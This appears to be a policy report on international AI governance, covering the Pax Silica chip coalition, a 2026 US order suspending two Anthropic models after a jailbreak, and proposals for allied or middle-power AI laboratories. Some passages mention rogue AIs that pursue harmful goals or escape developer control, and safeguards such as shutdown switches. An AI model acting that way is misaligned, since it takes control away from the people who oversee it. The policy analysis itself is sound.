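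A promise to hold back while a rival does the same is even more fragile. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. When the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, the United States followed within about two weeks. The pause had still lasted almost three years, and a treaty banning most kinds of test followed in 1963.

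By these standards, the Paris promise to publish test results has a fair chance of being kept. Publishing takes little effort, and outsiders can see whether the results appear. They would find it harder to check whether a company has a working shutdown mechanism, let alone whether it would use one while a competitor kept going. The Declaration also sets no numerical target, unlike the Basel and North Sea agreements.

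Governments still have good reasons to choose pledges. The Council of Europe's convention took about two years to negotiate, a long time in AI, and an American president needs the support of two thirds of the Senate to ratify a formal treaty. Leaders can revise a pledge when the technology changes, and may accept more ambitious wording if a breach has no legal consequences. Companies can sign pledges too, though Natorski argues that states still keep the decisive role in setting the agenda, negotiating and carrying out what is agreed. In Paris, for example, only governments could give legal force to any safety standards that OpenAI promised to follow.

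Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks governments should use that power now. In *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), he welcomed the calls for coordination but asked every country to license advanced AI, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, stop work on recursive self-improvement and exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. A country could adopt most of this without waiting for a treaty. But companies would take the threat of exclusion much more seriously from the European Union than from Sierra Leone, and a ban on self-improvement research would have little effect in a country that has no such research.

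The United Kingdom plans to seek a broader agreement when it leads the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would seek a single set of global standards. The G20 works by consensus, and the United States and China are both members, so either could block a text it disliked.

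## Can access to chips and models hold a coalition together?

A government that breaks the promises it made in Paris loses little except reputation. Access to technology could be a stronger incentive if countries that followed common rules got chips and models that others could not buy. The United States controls most of that supply, and since December 2025 it has brought more than 20 governments into Pax Silica, a group focused on AI supply chains. But the members have accepted few or no safety rules in return. In June 2026, an American order aimed at foreign users ended up cutting everyone off from two leading models.

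### How a club works

A club gives benefits only to members who meet its conditions, so outsiders have a reason to join. William Nordhaus, an American economist, applied the idea to climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Every country gains from a stable climate whether or not it cuts its own emissions, so each is tempted to leave the cuts to others. Nordhaus proposed that a group of countries adopt a common carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. In his simulations, groups that didn't penalize non-members held together only if they made very small cuts, while a small tariff could sustain a large group that made much deeper ones.

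In an AI club, members could deny outsiders technology instead of charging them a tariff. Suppose access to the club's chips and models is worth 10 to a country, and following the club's rules on testing and security costs it 6. The country gains 4 by joining and nothing by staying out, so it joins. If following the rules costs 12, it stays out.

Now suppose that the leading member can withdraw access whenever it likes. A country that loses access gives up the 10, but it has already paid the 6. It also loses another 5, because its hospitals and companies have come to rely on the models. If p is the probability that the leader cuts the country off, its expected gain from joining is:

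10(1 − p) − 5p − 6 = 4 − 15p

If members see a 10% risk that the leader will cut them off, their gain from joining falls from 4 to 2.5, and at about 27% it disappears. A government that thinks the risk is higher than that is better off outside the coalition, even though the rules cost no more than before. The leader could ask for rules that cost members up to 10 if nobody expected a cutoff, but only up to 7 at a risk of 20%, so it gets less safety for the same chips.

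Nordhaus's club is partly protected against this because each member trades with many others, so no single country can take away the whole benefit. In an AI coalition, the United States could take away most of the benefit.

### How the United States controls access

Under export controls, a company usually needs a government licence to send a listed product to a listed country. American controls also cover some goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. The United States began large-scale restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands limited exports of some chipmaking machines in 2023.

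In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that came close to Nordhaus's design. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China and Russia remained largely barred. Most other countries, including several members of the European Union, faced limits on quantity, but companies that met American security standards could supply more chips to data centres there. Access therefore depended partly on a safeguard, the protection of chips and model weights from theft. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply with most of it.

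Policy towards China has also changed quickly. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts that the United States required a licence for sales of NVIDIA's H20 chip to China in 2025 and later reversed the requirement. Such a reversal can weaken a coalition as much as a sudden ban. A country that accepts burdensome rules to get chips has less reason to keep them if the coalition's leader then sells similar chips to states that accept no such rules.

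### What Pax Silica's members have signed

Seven countries signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January and India in February. Tanner and colleagues list ten more that joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. That brought the total to 24. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the technology think tank ITIF, counts 25 by August. Some counts include Taiwan, which endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

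| Text | Signatories | Subject | What it contains on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at first, 24 after the June summit | Supply chains for minerals, energy, chips, networks and models | One mention of trustworthy systems |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, June 2026 | The United States and 34 others | Access to AI and its wider use | A preference for pro-growth policies over strict regulation |
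| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | The United States and nine others | Protection of sensitive technology and infrastructure | Protection against theft and hostile control |

A club offers its members benefits in return for following its rules, and the *Pax Silica Declaration* is weak on both. Members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, but they do not guarantee it. They favour cooperation in enforcing their national policies to protect sensitive technology, but they do not have to test models, report incidents or stop at any threshold, and the declaration is nonbinding in any case.

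The June statement gives safety even less support. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), the signatories committed to favoring pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. A government that later wanted mandatory pre-deployment testing would have to explain how it fits with that commitment.

Some benefits are more concrete, though small. The State Department has invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. One aim is a system that verifies the origin of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals so that they clear customs faster. It will start with Panama's ports and may later extend to other members. Faster shipping is a real benefit of membership, but it is hardly enough to make a country change how it regulates frontier models.

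The group signed its most detailed text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, on 15 November. Reports differ on the number of signatories. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) counts nine governments, citing the Financial Times. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the State Department's release names ten: the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The same ten had joined the group by February, and they signed at a "founders retreat", so the small number does not show that later members refused. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, said that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign that week.

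The signatories agreed to protect two kinds of asset. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge that could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and digital platforms. The declaration also proposes five working groups:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
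- cooperation along the supply chain
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI

The signatories have no common list of technologies to control and no binding limit on exports. Their efforts could still help with one safeguard, the protection of model weights. But protecting weights doesn't ensure that developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release. The fifth working group might take up testing, though the State Department's account doesn't describe any requirement to do so.

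### Who joined, and at what price

Pax Silica includes Qatar, which offers capital and energy. Canada, a democracy with its own AI institute, attended the launch as a guest but is not a member. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call the group inconsistent for leaving out Canada and Mexico.

Joining was controversial in Europe. Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* reported that France held up the Commission's mandate to negotiate in March 2026. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* describes French fears that the pact was an attempt to colonise Europe and contradicted Europe's plans for technological independence. The Commission thought that coordinating with like-minded partners would help European firms, and wanted the Union to join as a bloc instead of country by country.

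The Commission also saw the danger of losing access, and planned to ask the United States to confirm that Europe could buy advanced chips "without any export restrictions", according to Agence Europe. It argued that a joint statement of August 2025 already guaranteed this access, and it reserved the Union's freedom to regulate. These requests are sensible for a country in the example's position, because a credible guarantee lowers p. But Pax Silica cannot supply one while it remains nonbinding. Nonbinding instruments also fall outside the treaty procedure under which the European Parliament may have to consent, according to Verfassungsblog (2026), a site for constitutional lawyers.

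The projects also place burdens on people who live near them. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of Filipinos protested in November against a planned Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. A government may find such opposition harder to bear than anything in the declaration.

### Nineteen days without two models

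On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. They became available again on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

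Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (Yao Xu and Guo Borui, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic attributed the order to a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" of Fable 5, meaning one that works only in limited circumstances. Anthropic argued that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same thing. If that was right, suspending two models gave little protection while the others remained on sale. Nationality was also a crude test of danger, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal.

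The order came at an awkward time, a day after Amodei published an essay supporting a democratic coalition that would share parts of the AI supply chain. In February, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, rejected "weaponised dependency" as India joined the group, according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). Four months later, companies in India and every other member state lost access to two of the best American models, though they had broken no rules.

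Allied governments nevertheless kept joining. The European Union, Germany and the Netherlands signed the Pax Silica Declaration about two weeks into the suspension. They may have cared more about chips and minerals than about two models. The declaration also required very little of them. In the earlier example, if the rules impose no burden, a country should join unless it puts the risk of losing access above about 67%. The signatures are therefore weak evidence that governments trusted Washington, and they do not show that these governments would accept burdensome safety rules on the same terms.

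Analysts were harsher. Cameron Kerry, who wrote about the summer's summits with Tanner and colleagues, called the order an embargo that "scorches" the administration's hopes of exporting American AI in the title of a commentary published on 1 July. The Brookings paper treats the episode as proof that middle powers can keep their formal sovereignty and still lose practical control of systems that their industry, hospitals and armed forces need. Yao and Guo conclude that companies may support national strategy in the hope that it will protect them from their government, and then find that it does not.

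### The American case for keeping control

The United States has serious reasons to keep the power to suspend access to AI models. If a released model turns out to help attackers break into electricity grids, someone has to restrict it within hours, and consulting two dozen governments first could take weeks, so a promise never to suspend access would be unsafe. Export controls are also one of the few tools Washington has to force a company to act quickly.

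Another worry is diversion, because chips can be resold and stolen model weights copied. A coalition that shares both is only as secure as its most careless member. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and a rival organisation that China founded in July. American officials would want to be able to stop supplying a member that passed technology on. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Helberg described American security as inseparable from the country's technological edge.

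In *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026), Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, makes a more hopeful argument for American leadership. He points out that no country has every part of the supply chain and that joint projects can bind even states as far apart politically as Israel and Qatar. Countries that build on American chips, cloud services and models will face switching costs for decades, which he expects to make the coalition hard to break. But he warns that Washington will provoke a backlash if it treats its partners "as vassals rather than stakeholders".

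Switching costs can keep a member in the coalition after it has joined, but they also make being cut off more harmful. In the example, this added harm is the extra loss of 5. If it were 20, the country would refuse to join whenever the risk of being cut off was above about 13%. Long-lasting dependence thus makes the decision to join harder, unless the leader can reassure people about its later conduct.

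The United States could make coalition members' access more predictable without giving up its emergency power to suspend it. It could state in advance what would justify a suspension, tell members' AI institutes the reason immediately, and set a date when the restriction ends unless officials renew it. It could also apply the same restrictions to members' citizens as to its own. An order against a dangerous model would then affect Americans too, and domestic customers would complain if it was unnecessary. None of this would completely bind a future president, as the fate of the 2025 chip rule suggests.

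### The draft letter on "duplicative initiatives"

In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the countries that had signed the June statement. According to Brookings, the draft describes the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment rather than a membership subscription, and says the countries cannot combine it with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft was undated, Reuters could not establish whether officials would send it, and the State Department declined to comment.

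The obvious target was China's new organisation, but the draft does not name China, and its wording is broad enough to cover a joint computing project between, say, Japan and Europe. To remain eligible for American technology, a member would then have to give up projects that protect it against losing that technology, and the declaration does not even guarantee access in return. The June suspension gave partners a reason to depend less on the United States, and enforcing such a rule so soon afterwards would ask them to depend on it more.

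### How middle powers could hedge

The Brookings paper recommends that middle powers stay in Pax Silica where it serves them and also build some capacity of their own. Europe, Japan and South Korea cannot match American spending. Five US companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure. But middle powers could try to ensure that no single government can stop their most important systems.

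Pooled procurement would use governments' combined buying power. Under the proposal, participating governments would commit a fixed share of spending in fields such as telecommunications, defence and robotics, and open their tenders to one another's suppliers. Public authorities in the European Union buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and construction a year. Even 1% of that would be €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer for the Union's planned AI "gigafactories". Companies can borrow against firm orders, as Airbus did when it developed aircraft for customers who had already committed to buy them. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had little capital and no product that anyone was responsible for delivering, and it never produced a competitor to the large American cloud providers. World trade rules limit favouritism towards particular suppliers, so the buyers would have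 to justify their choices on grounds such as security.

Governments could also share computing power and buy chips together for a common reserve. In July the Commission opened a tender for up to seven gigafactories, but the first will probably not run before mid-2028. Japan's Noetra project, backed by 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for robots and factories. It plans to use about 27,500 NVIDIA chips, so it will still depend on American export policy. A reserve would keep existing systems running during a short suspension like the one in June, but it would not be enough for a long race to build larger models.

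Open-weight models are the cheapest way for a country to protect itself against being cut off. Many of the best come from China, and a hospital or power company would have to check them carefully before relying on them. Having this fallback makes joining a club less risky, but it also makes staying out more attractive. Suppose the fallback is worth 2, after costs, to a country that stays out or is cut off, and prevents the extra loss from being cut off. Joining is then worthwhile if the risk of being cut off is below 25%, almost the same limit as before. However, even a perfectly reliable leader can now ask only for rules whose burden is at most 8, down from 10. As open-weight models improve, access to closed models will persuade fewer countries to accept strict safety rules.

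The paper proposes a club of middle powers in which members contribute money, energy, data or market access in return for rights to shared infrastructure. Large allocations would need a supermajority, so that no member could dominate or block the rest. Members would lose access if they stopped contributing. The club could also make access conditional on testing or security for model weights, and it would be harder for any single government to abuse the power to exclude others. But this club would have much less to offer than one led by the United States, and it might provoke Washington, which could attach conditions to chip licences or use security ties to discourage members.

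The United States also needs the middle powers, since American chip companies rely on Dutch lithography machines, Japanese materials and South Korean memory. Brookings advises against using this dependence as a threat, since that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid, and hopes that mutual dependence will encourage restraint on all sides. The advice is prudent for protecting supply, but it leaves a safety problem unsolved. The United States can set conditions for countries that want its chips, but most frontier models come from companies based in the United States, and no other member of Pax Silica has asked it to accept safety conditions for those models.

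## What new institutions have been proposed?

The countries in Pax Silica share a supply chain, but they have no common safety rules or frontier model. Several proposed institutions would supply one or the other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants democracies to trade chips freely with one another and test models by compatible rules. Two other plans would have governments build frontier models together, one under American leadership and one without the United States. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, has proposed non-profit laboratories that would develop defences against dangerous AI. All four plans leave important terms undecided.

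| Design | Members | Who decides | Who pays | Who holds the model weights | Lever against racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of democracies | Democracies first, then any country that meets the standards | Each state for itself | Not specified | The companies | Common testing rules, and a longer lead over countries without chips |
| US-led allied partnership | The United States, its democratic allies and leading companies | The US government, after consulting the others | Governments and companies | The project, on American soil, and perhaps licensed bodies in member countries | Fewer racers |
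| Middle-power laboratory | Not fixed | Appointed managers, under the members' oversight | Members, in money or in kind | For the founders to settle | Bargaining power, and a careful competitor that attracts talent |
| Network of defensive laboratories | Non-profit laboratories in several democracies | The laboratories, under rules from an umbrella body | Mostly governments | Not specified | Shared research, and a ban on seeking dominance |

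### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make repression permanent. In June 2026 he therefore proposed a coalition of democracies with six goals:

- share chips and chipmaking machines among members, and deny them to adversaries
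- coordinate rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and track misuse together
- spread the economic benefits, for example by aligning the approval of new medicines
- defend one another with AI and against it, including with drones and shared intelligence
- reject AI-powered repression, and protect civil liberties at home
- coordinate economic support if AI destroys jobs

The safety rules would be an international version of those he proposes for the United States, which he models on the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research, which could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to protect their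 weights and report serious incidents promptly.

Such common rules would stop competitors inside the coalition from gaining an advantage by skipping tests. Amodei relies on a longer lead over competitors outside it, and wants tighter export controls to protect that lead. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support, since a leader with a distant rival has less reason to cut safety. But a coalition that intends to "contain and outcompete" other governments may provoke them to race harder.

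Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, and Amodei mentions no votes, budget or secretariat. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and gradually admit other countries that were willing to meet its standards in exchange for the benefits. He hopes the whole world will eventually join. He does not say who would certify that a country meets the standards, or what would happen to a member that stopped meeting them.

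This looseness makes the coalition easier to start, but it also invites the objection that nothing would restrain the strongest member, as the US order against Anthropic's models showed that same month. Amodei's domestic proposal partly addresses this objection. He would limit the government's blocking power to the four dangers, require the government to take account of a third party's assessment, and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. An order like the one in June would have been harder to issue under such a law. But only the US Congress could pass it, and the other members would have no say if Congress later repealed it.

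Amodei also has a commercial interest in the plan. It would leave Anthropic's Chinese competitors with fewer chips, and Anthropic would sell its models to coalition members. The company has promised substantial funding to promote its legislative proposals. But Amodei is asking for a regulator that could block Anthropic's releases, which a company interested only in sales would probably not want. Such rules may still burden large developers less than a smaller competitor that has just crossed the threshold.

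### The proposals at Évian

Amodei took a version of the plan to the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, on 17 June. At a closed lunch with President Trump and other leaders, he and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Amodei proposed structured access to frontier models (access on agreed terms), trade in chips and critical components that excludes China, and cooperation against AI-assisted hacking and bioterrorism. The article draws on anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC.

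OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and give nations a place to cooperate. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) treats the three men's proposals as one plan and compares it to a NATO for AI. The comparison seems to fit Amodei's proposal better than Altman's. The text OpenAI released does not exclude China, and a testing standard could hardly be globally accepted if the second-largest AI power took no part.

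Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead, but the lunch produced no commitments. The leaders had reason to be careful about the advice, because all three companies are American and a US-led scheme for access would bring governments to them as customers. The heads of Mistral, Cohere and Sakana AI, which offer French, Canadian and Japanese alternatives, were also at the lunch and had the opposite interest.

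### An allied project under American control

Amodei would leave companies to build the models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies build them in a public-private partnership. The other members would be the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia and EU states such as France and the Netherlands. NVIDIA, ASML, TSMC and the big American AI developers would join as partners and could profit from the results.

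The partnership would start with a pilot. Its members would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build one large cluster and train one frontier model on it, with outside tests before, during and after training. If the pilot went well, they would repeat the process with each new generation of chips, about every one to two years. Later, chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps for a time to no one else. Private developers could then join the partnership, build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models. Belfield thinks this could reduce the number of Western frontier projects from about four to one without a law against private training.

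Belfield would exclude adversaries because he considers the risk of espionage too high, but they could receive edited risk assessments and notice of training runs. He argues that they would have less to fear from a joint project than from a purely American one, because the United States would find it hard to prepare a surprise attack while keeping several allied governments and companies informed.

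Belfield considers three voting systems: consensus, one vote per country, and votes weighted by financial contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund. He expects the United States to reject all three, since its partners could block or outvote it. He thinks it more likely that the US government would make decisions after notifying and consulting its partners. The clusters would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies. Allies could use the model through an online interface. Alternatively, the partnership could send the weights to licensed bodies in each country, and inspectors would check that nobody copied them or retrained the model for dangerous purposes. Belfield compares this with shipping low-enriched uranium to power stations, but theft of weights would be harder to detect because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place.

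The most serious objection is that allies would help pay for an American monopoly. If the US government misused the model or made a grave mistake, no comparable project in the West could counter it. Belfield accepts that the plan concentrates power but replies that rising costs are doing so anyway. He also points out that allies could object or withdraw, and that the United States needs their chipmaking machines, materials and researchers. He ranks the partnership above a private project and a national one on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and two other criteria. He ranks it below a national project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his judgements and are not based on measurements.

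Withdrawal would be a strong threat at first but would weaken over time. If the Netherlands left after the partnership had trained a very powerful model, the Dutch could refuse to supply machines for making the next generation of chips, but the existing model would remain in the United States.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, suggests terms that would give allies more control. It proposes nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later. The United States would have 52% of the shares and could settle most questions alone. But decisions about the goals trained into a model, its deployment and the release of its weights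 would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

The requirement for founders' agreement is the main limit on the United States' power. The other eight founders would have only 15% of the shares between them. If no other country had bought in yet, the United States would hold 52 of the 67 voting shares, or 78%, and could reach two thirds by itself, but it would still need five other founders to agree.

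Physical safeguards would back up these votes. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all founding members would have access to shutdown switches. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the model weights and split them among the founders, and six founders would have to agree to unlock them. This would make it harder for the United States to seize the model, though the split would protect a stored copy better than one already running on American machines.

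Members would also have to stop frontier training outside the project. Non-member countries that also stopped frontier training would receive cheap access to the project's models and part of a 10% shareholding reserved for countries in good standing. The riskiest part of the plan is its proposal for training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. These runs would give the project a lead, which it would use to slow down at dangerous moments. If its members could not agree to slow down, they would only have made powerful AI arrive sooner.

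### A laboratory for middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint laboratory for middle powers, which it calls "AI bridge powers". The researchers, who are mostly European and include Bengio, reject dependence on either the United States or China. Protecting democratic values is among their aims, but they name no founding members and set no formal test of democracy.

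The laboratory would have a few main sites and use computing centres in several countries. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and could receive licences to the models in proportion to their contributions. Abecassis and colleagues assume licensing for illustration, but the founders could instead publish the weights or keep them in a central body that gives members access. Governments would oversee appointed managers, who could make everyday decisions without waiting for a consensus, though Abecassis and colleagues propose no formula for how governments would vote.

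The laboratory's main purpose is to protect its members' independence. It is a doubtful remedy for the AI race, since it would add a competitor. Abecassis and colleagues hope that the laboratory could work on reliable AI because it would have no shareholders, that its example would push other developers to compete for talent by behaving responsibly, and that its members could prevent the United States or China from setting the rules alone. They also expect it to strengthen members' armed forces, which would give other countries a reason to see it as another rival.

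Private companies have already started to combine across borders. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) links the Canadian developer's expansion, including a deal with Germany's Aleph Alpha, to many countries' efforts to build alternatives to American and Chinese technology. None of these companies has yet reached the frontier.

### Could middle powers reach the frontier?

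Abecassis and colleagues claim that a joint laboratory can produce frontier models. They project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the cost of the leading computing cluster will rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. When they wrote, the European Union had committed more than €20 billion to AI computing centres, so on these figures Europe could pay for roughly one leading cluster.

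But besides one cluster and one successful run, a frontier developer has to pay for failed runs, many experiments and, soon afterwards, a successor model. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their projections are uncertain. They mention that Amodei had expected runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026, while they projected $1.1 billion for that year.

American spending has also risen steeply since they wrote. According to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, the largest cloud companies' capital spending grew from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026, with about $1.1 trillion forecast for 2027. The whole European commitment is about 3% of the 2026 figure. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the cloud companies also need machines to serve billions of customers, and a new laboratory would not need those at first.

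Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that the laboratory would need $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year, about a sixth of what the cloud companies spent in 2026. About three million advanced chips and their data centres would cost $275–300 billion. Staff would cost another $65 billion, partly because researchers would have to give up valuable shares in American companies. He sets aside $80 billion for lower energy bills and other payments to keep the support of voters and host regions. Leicht says his figures might be off by a lot, but even half his total would be more than ten times the European commitment. The five large computing centres in the 2025 plan would have about 500,000 chips between them, a sixth of the number in his estimate.

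Rich democracies could borrow this much, as several did during the pandemic and the energy crisis. But they might still be unable to buy the chips, because both plans rely on American suppliers and Washington could refuse export licences once the laboratory looked likely to succeed. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines and other supplies that NVIDIA needs, so that NVIDIA lobbies on the coalition's behalf. However, he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, since they depend on American protection. Without Japan and South Korea, the coalition would have fewer supplies to withhold.

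Talent is a more promising resource. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure may overstate how many could be recruited, since it would include a Canadian who has spent ten years at an American laboratory and may not want to leave.

They also argue that clever methods can replace some spending, as they did at DeepSeek and Mistral, whose models came fairly close to the frontier at lower cost. Leicht replies that the low figures quoted for such models cover only the final training run. He adds that frontier developers now use their own AI agents to speed up research, and that Anthropic has limited the use of its strongest models to build competing ones. A newcomer would therefore start with slower tools as well as fewer chips.

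On present commitments, then, middle powers could probably produce a good model but not keep up with the frontier. Leicht's main objection is that a laboratory somewhat behind the frontier would do little for their independence. Middle powers can buy the best American models as long as the United States keeps selling them, and a second-best model would not protect them if it stopped. Abecassis and colleagues reply that the money would not be wasted, since members would gain researchers, data and computing centres even if the laboratory fell short. But they concede that only models close to the frontier would remove the vulnerability they set out to address.

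In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) suggests that the right choice depends on how fast frontier AI advances and how much better the best models are than cheap alternatives, both of which are unknown. Washington would have the strongest reasons to restrict access if progress were fast and hard to copy. In that case, Winter-Levy would prefer that some countries protect themselves by controlling something the American supply chain needs, which would also be useful in almost every other case. A government that accepted this advice would invest in its chip industry before it paid for a joint model.

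### Bengio's defensive laboratories

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) worries about "rogue AIs", systems that pursue harmful goals because someone instructs them to or because their developers have lost control of them. He argues that regulation will not stop every rogue AI, so humanity also needs safe AI systems that can defend it. He proposes that several democracies fund independent, non-profit laboratories to develop these defensive systems.

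The laboratories would share discoveries with one another but keep their defensive methods secret from outsiders, because attackers who knew the methods could design ways around them. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the work, set rules and safety standards, and perhaps pool computing power and some of the funding. It would also work with a global body, ideally linked to the United Nations, so that other countries, including non-democratic ones, could adopt some of the safety methods. The rules would forbid the laboratories from using AI for military or economic dominance. Bengio does not specify a voting system, budget or list of members.

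Avoiding a single point of failure and excessive concentration of power is central to Bengio's *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, a short summary on his website. He wants several laboratories so that if a member country's democracy collapsed, or one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, the others would have systems at least as capable. The partnership that Belfield describes would instead put the riskiest work in one place, where it is easier to guard.

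An AI able to defeat a superhuman attacker must itself be extremely powerful, so each laboratory would be building the kind of system that Bengio fears. He admits that nobody knows how to guarantee that such a system is safe. More laboratories would also mean more chances of an accident or theft, and because they would share their results, a spy in the least secure one could obtain them all. Bengio replies that the laboratories would have less reason to cut corners because they would have no investors to satisfy and no military advantage to seek. Because they would be equally strong, the others could also contain an accident at any one of them. This works if defence is about as easy as attack. But a capable defensive AI might respond to an engineered pathogen too late to help the first victims.

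Bengio has since put more emphasis on slowing AI down and on national independence. The 2025 blueprint he co-wrote discusses competitiveness and military strength, which he treated in his 2023 essay as temptations to guard against. The Logic's *Bengio says Canada can't go it alone* reports his view that Canada must join like-minded democracies to build and regulate AI, or face domination by the United States, China and their technology companies. In September 2026, he told AFP (2026) that "we're losing control."

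He is also co-president and scientific director of LawZero, which works on AI that is safe by design. According to *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026), he recently wrote an open letter asking employees of frontier companies to consider leaving. Mass departures could slow those companies and give public laboratories the staff they need, but the network he proposed in 2023 does not exist yet, so it cannot hire the people who leave.

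Regulation by middle powers has supporters in Canada too. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a meeting in Ottawa where participants discussed a new authority over AI companies. One speaker said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, nothing would happen.

### How well CERN and Intelsat fit

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 because accelerators had become too expensive for any one of them. Governments face a similar problem with large AI clusters. CERN built its machines one after another, each bigger than the last, so members could judge one investment before making the next. Belfield's proposal follows the same approach, with a pilot and later phases. Abecassis and colleagues adopt CERN's principle that members contribute in proportion to their means, and would extend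 it to chips and staff.

The comparison with CERN fails on secrecy, because CERN's founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results generally available. A frontier laboratory that published everything would give its weights to anyone who wanted to misuse them, and Bengio's proposed laboratories could not do their job if attackers could read their methods. Delays also matter less at CERN, because the particles it looks for don't change in the meantime. Its largest collider took 14 years from approval to first beam, whereas an AI model that arrived even two years late would be obsolete.

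Belfield therefore prefers the F-35 fighter programme as a model. The United States led the programme and several allies helped to fund it. Allies joined in three tiers, and those that paid more got more of the technology and earlier delivery. This arrangement is closer to how the United States shares sensitive technology, but Belfield notes that the programme became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

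Intelsat, which set up the first global network of communications satellites, had more in common with frontier AI. The technology was commercial as well as strategic, and the United States was far ahead. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the interim terms that the United States agreed with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in 1964. Votes depended on use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes, so the United States needed the support of at least one European member. If there was no agreement within 60 days, some of these decisions needed only another 8.5%, which Canada, Japan and Australia could supply together. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

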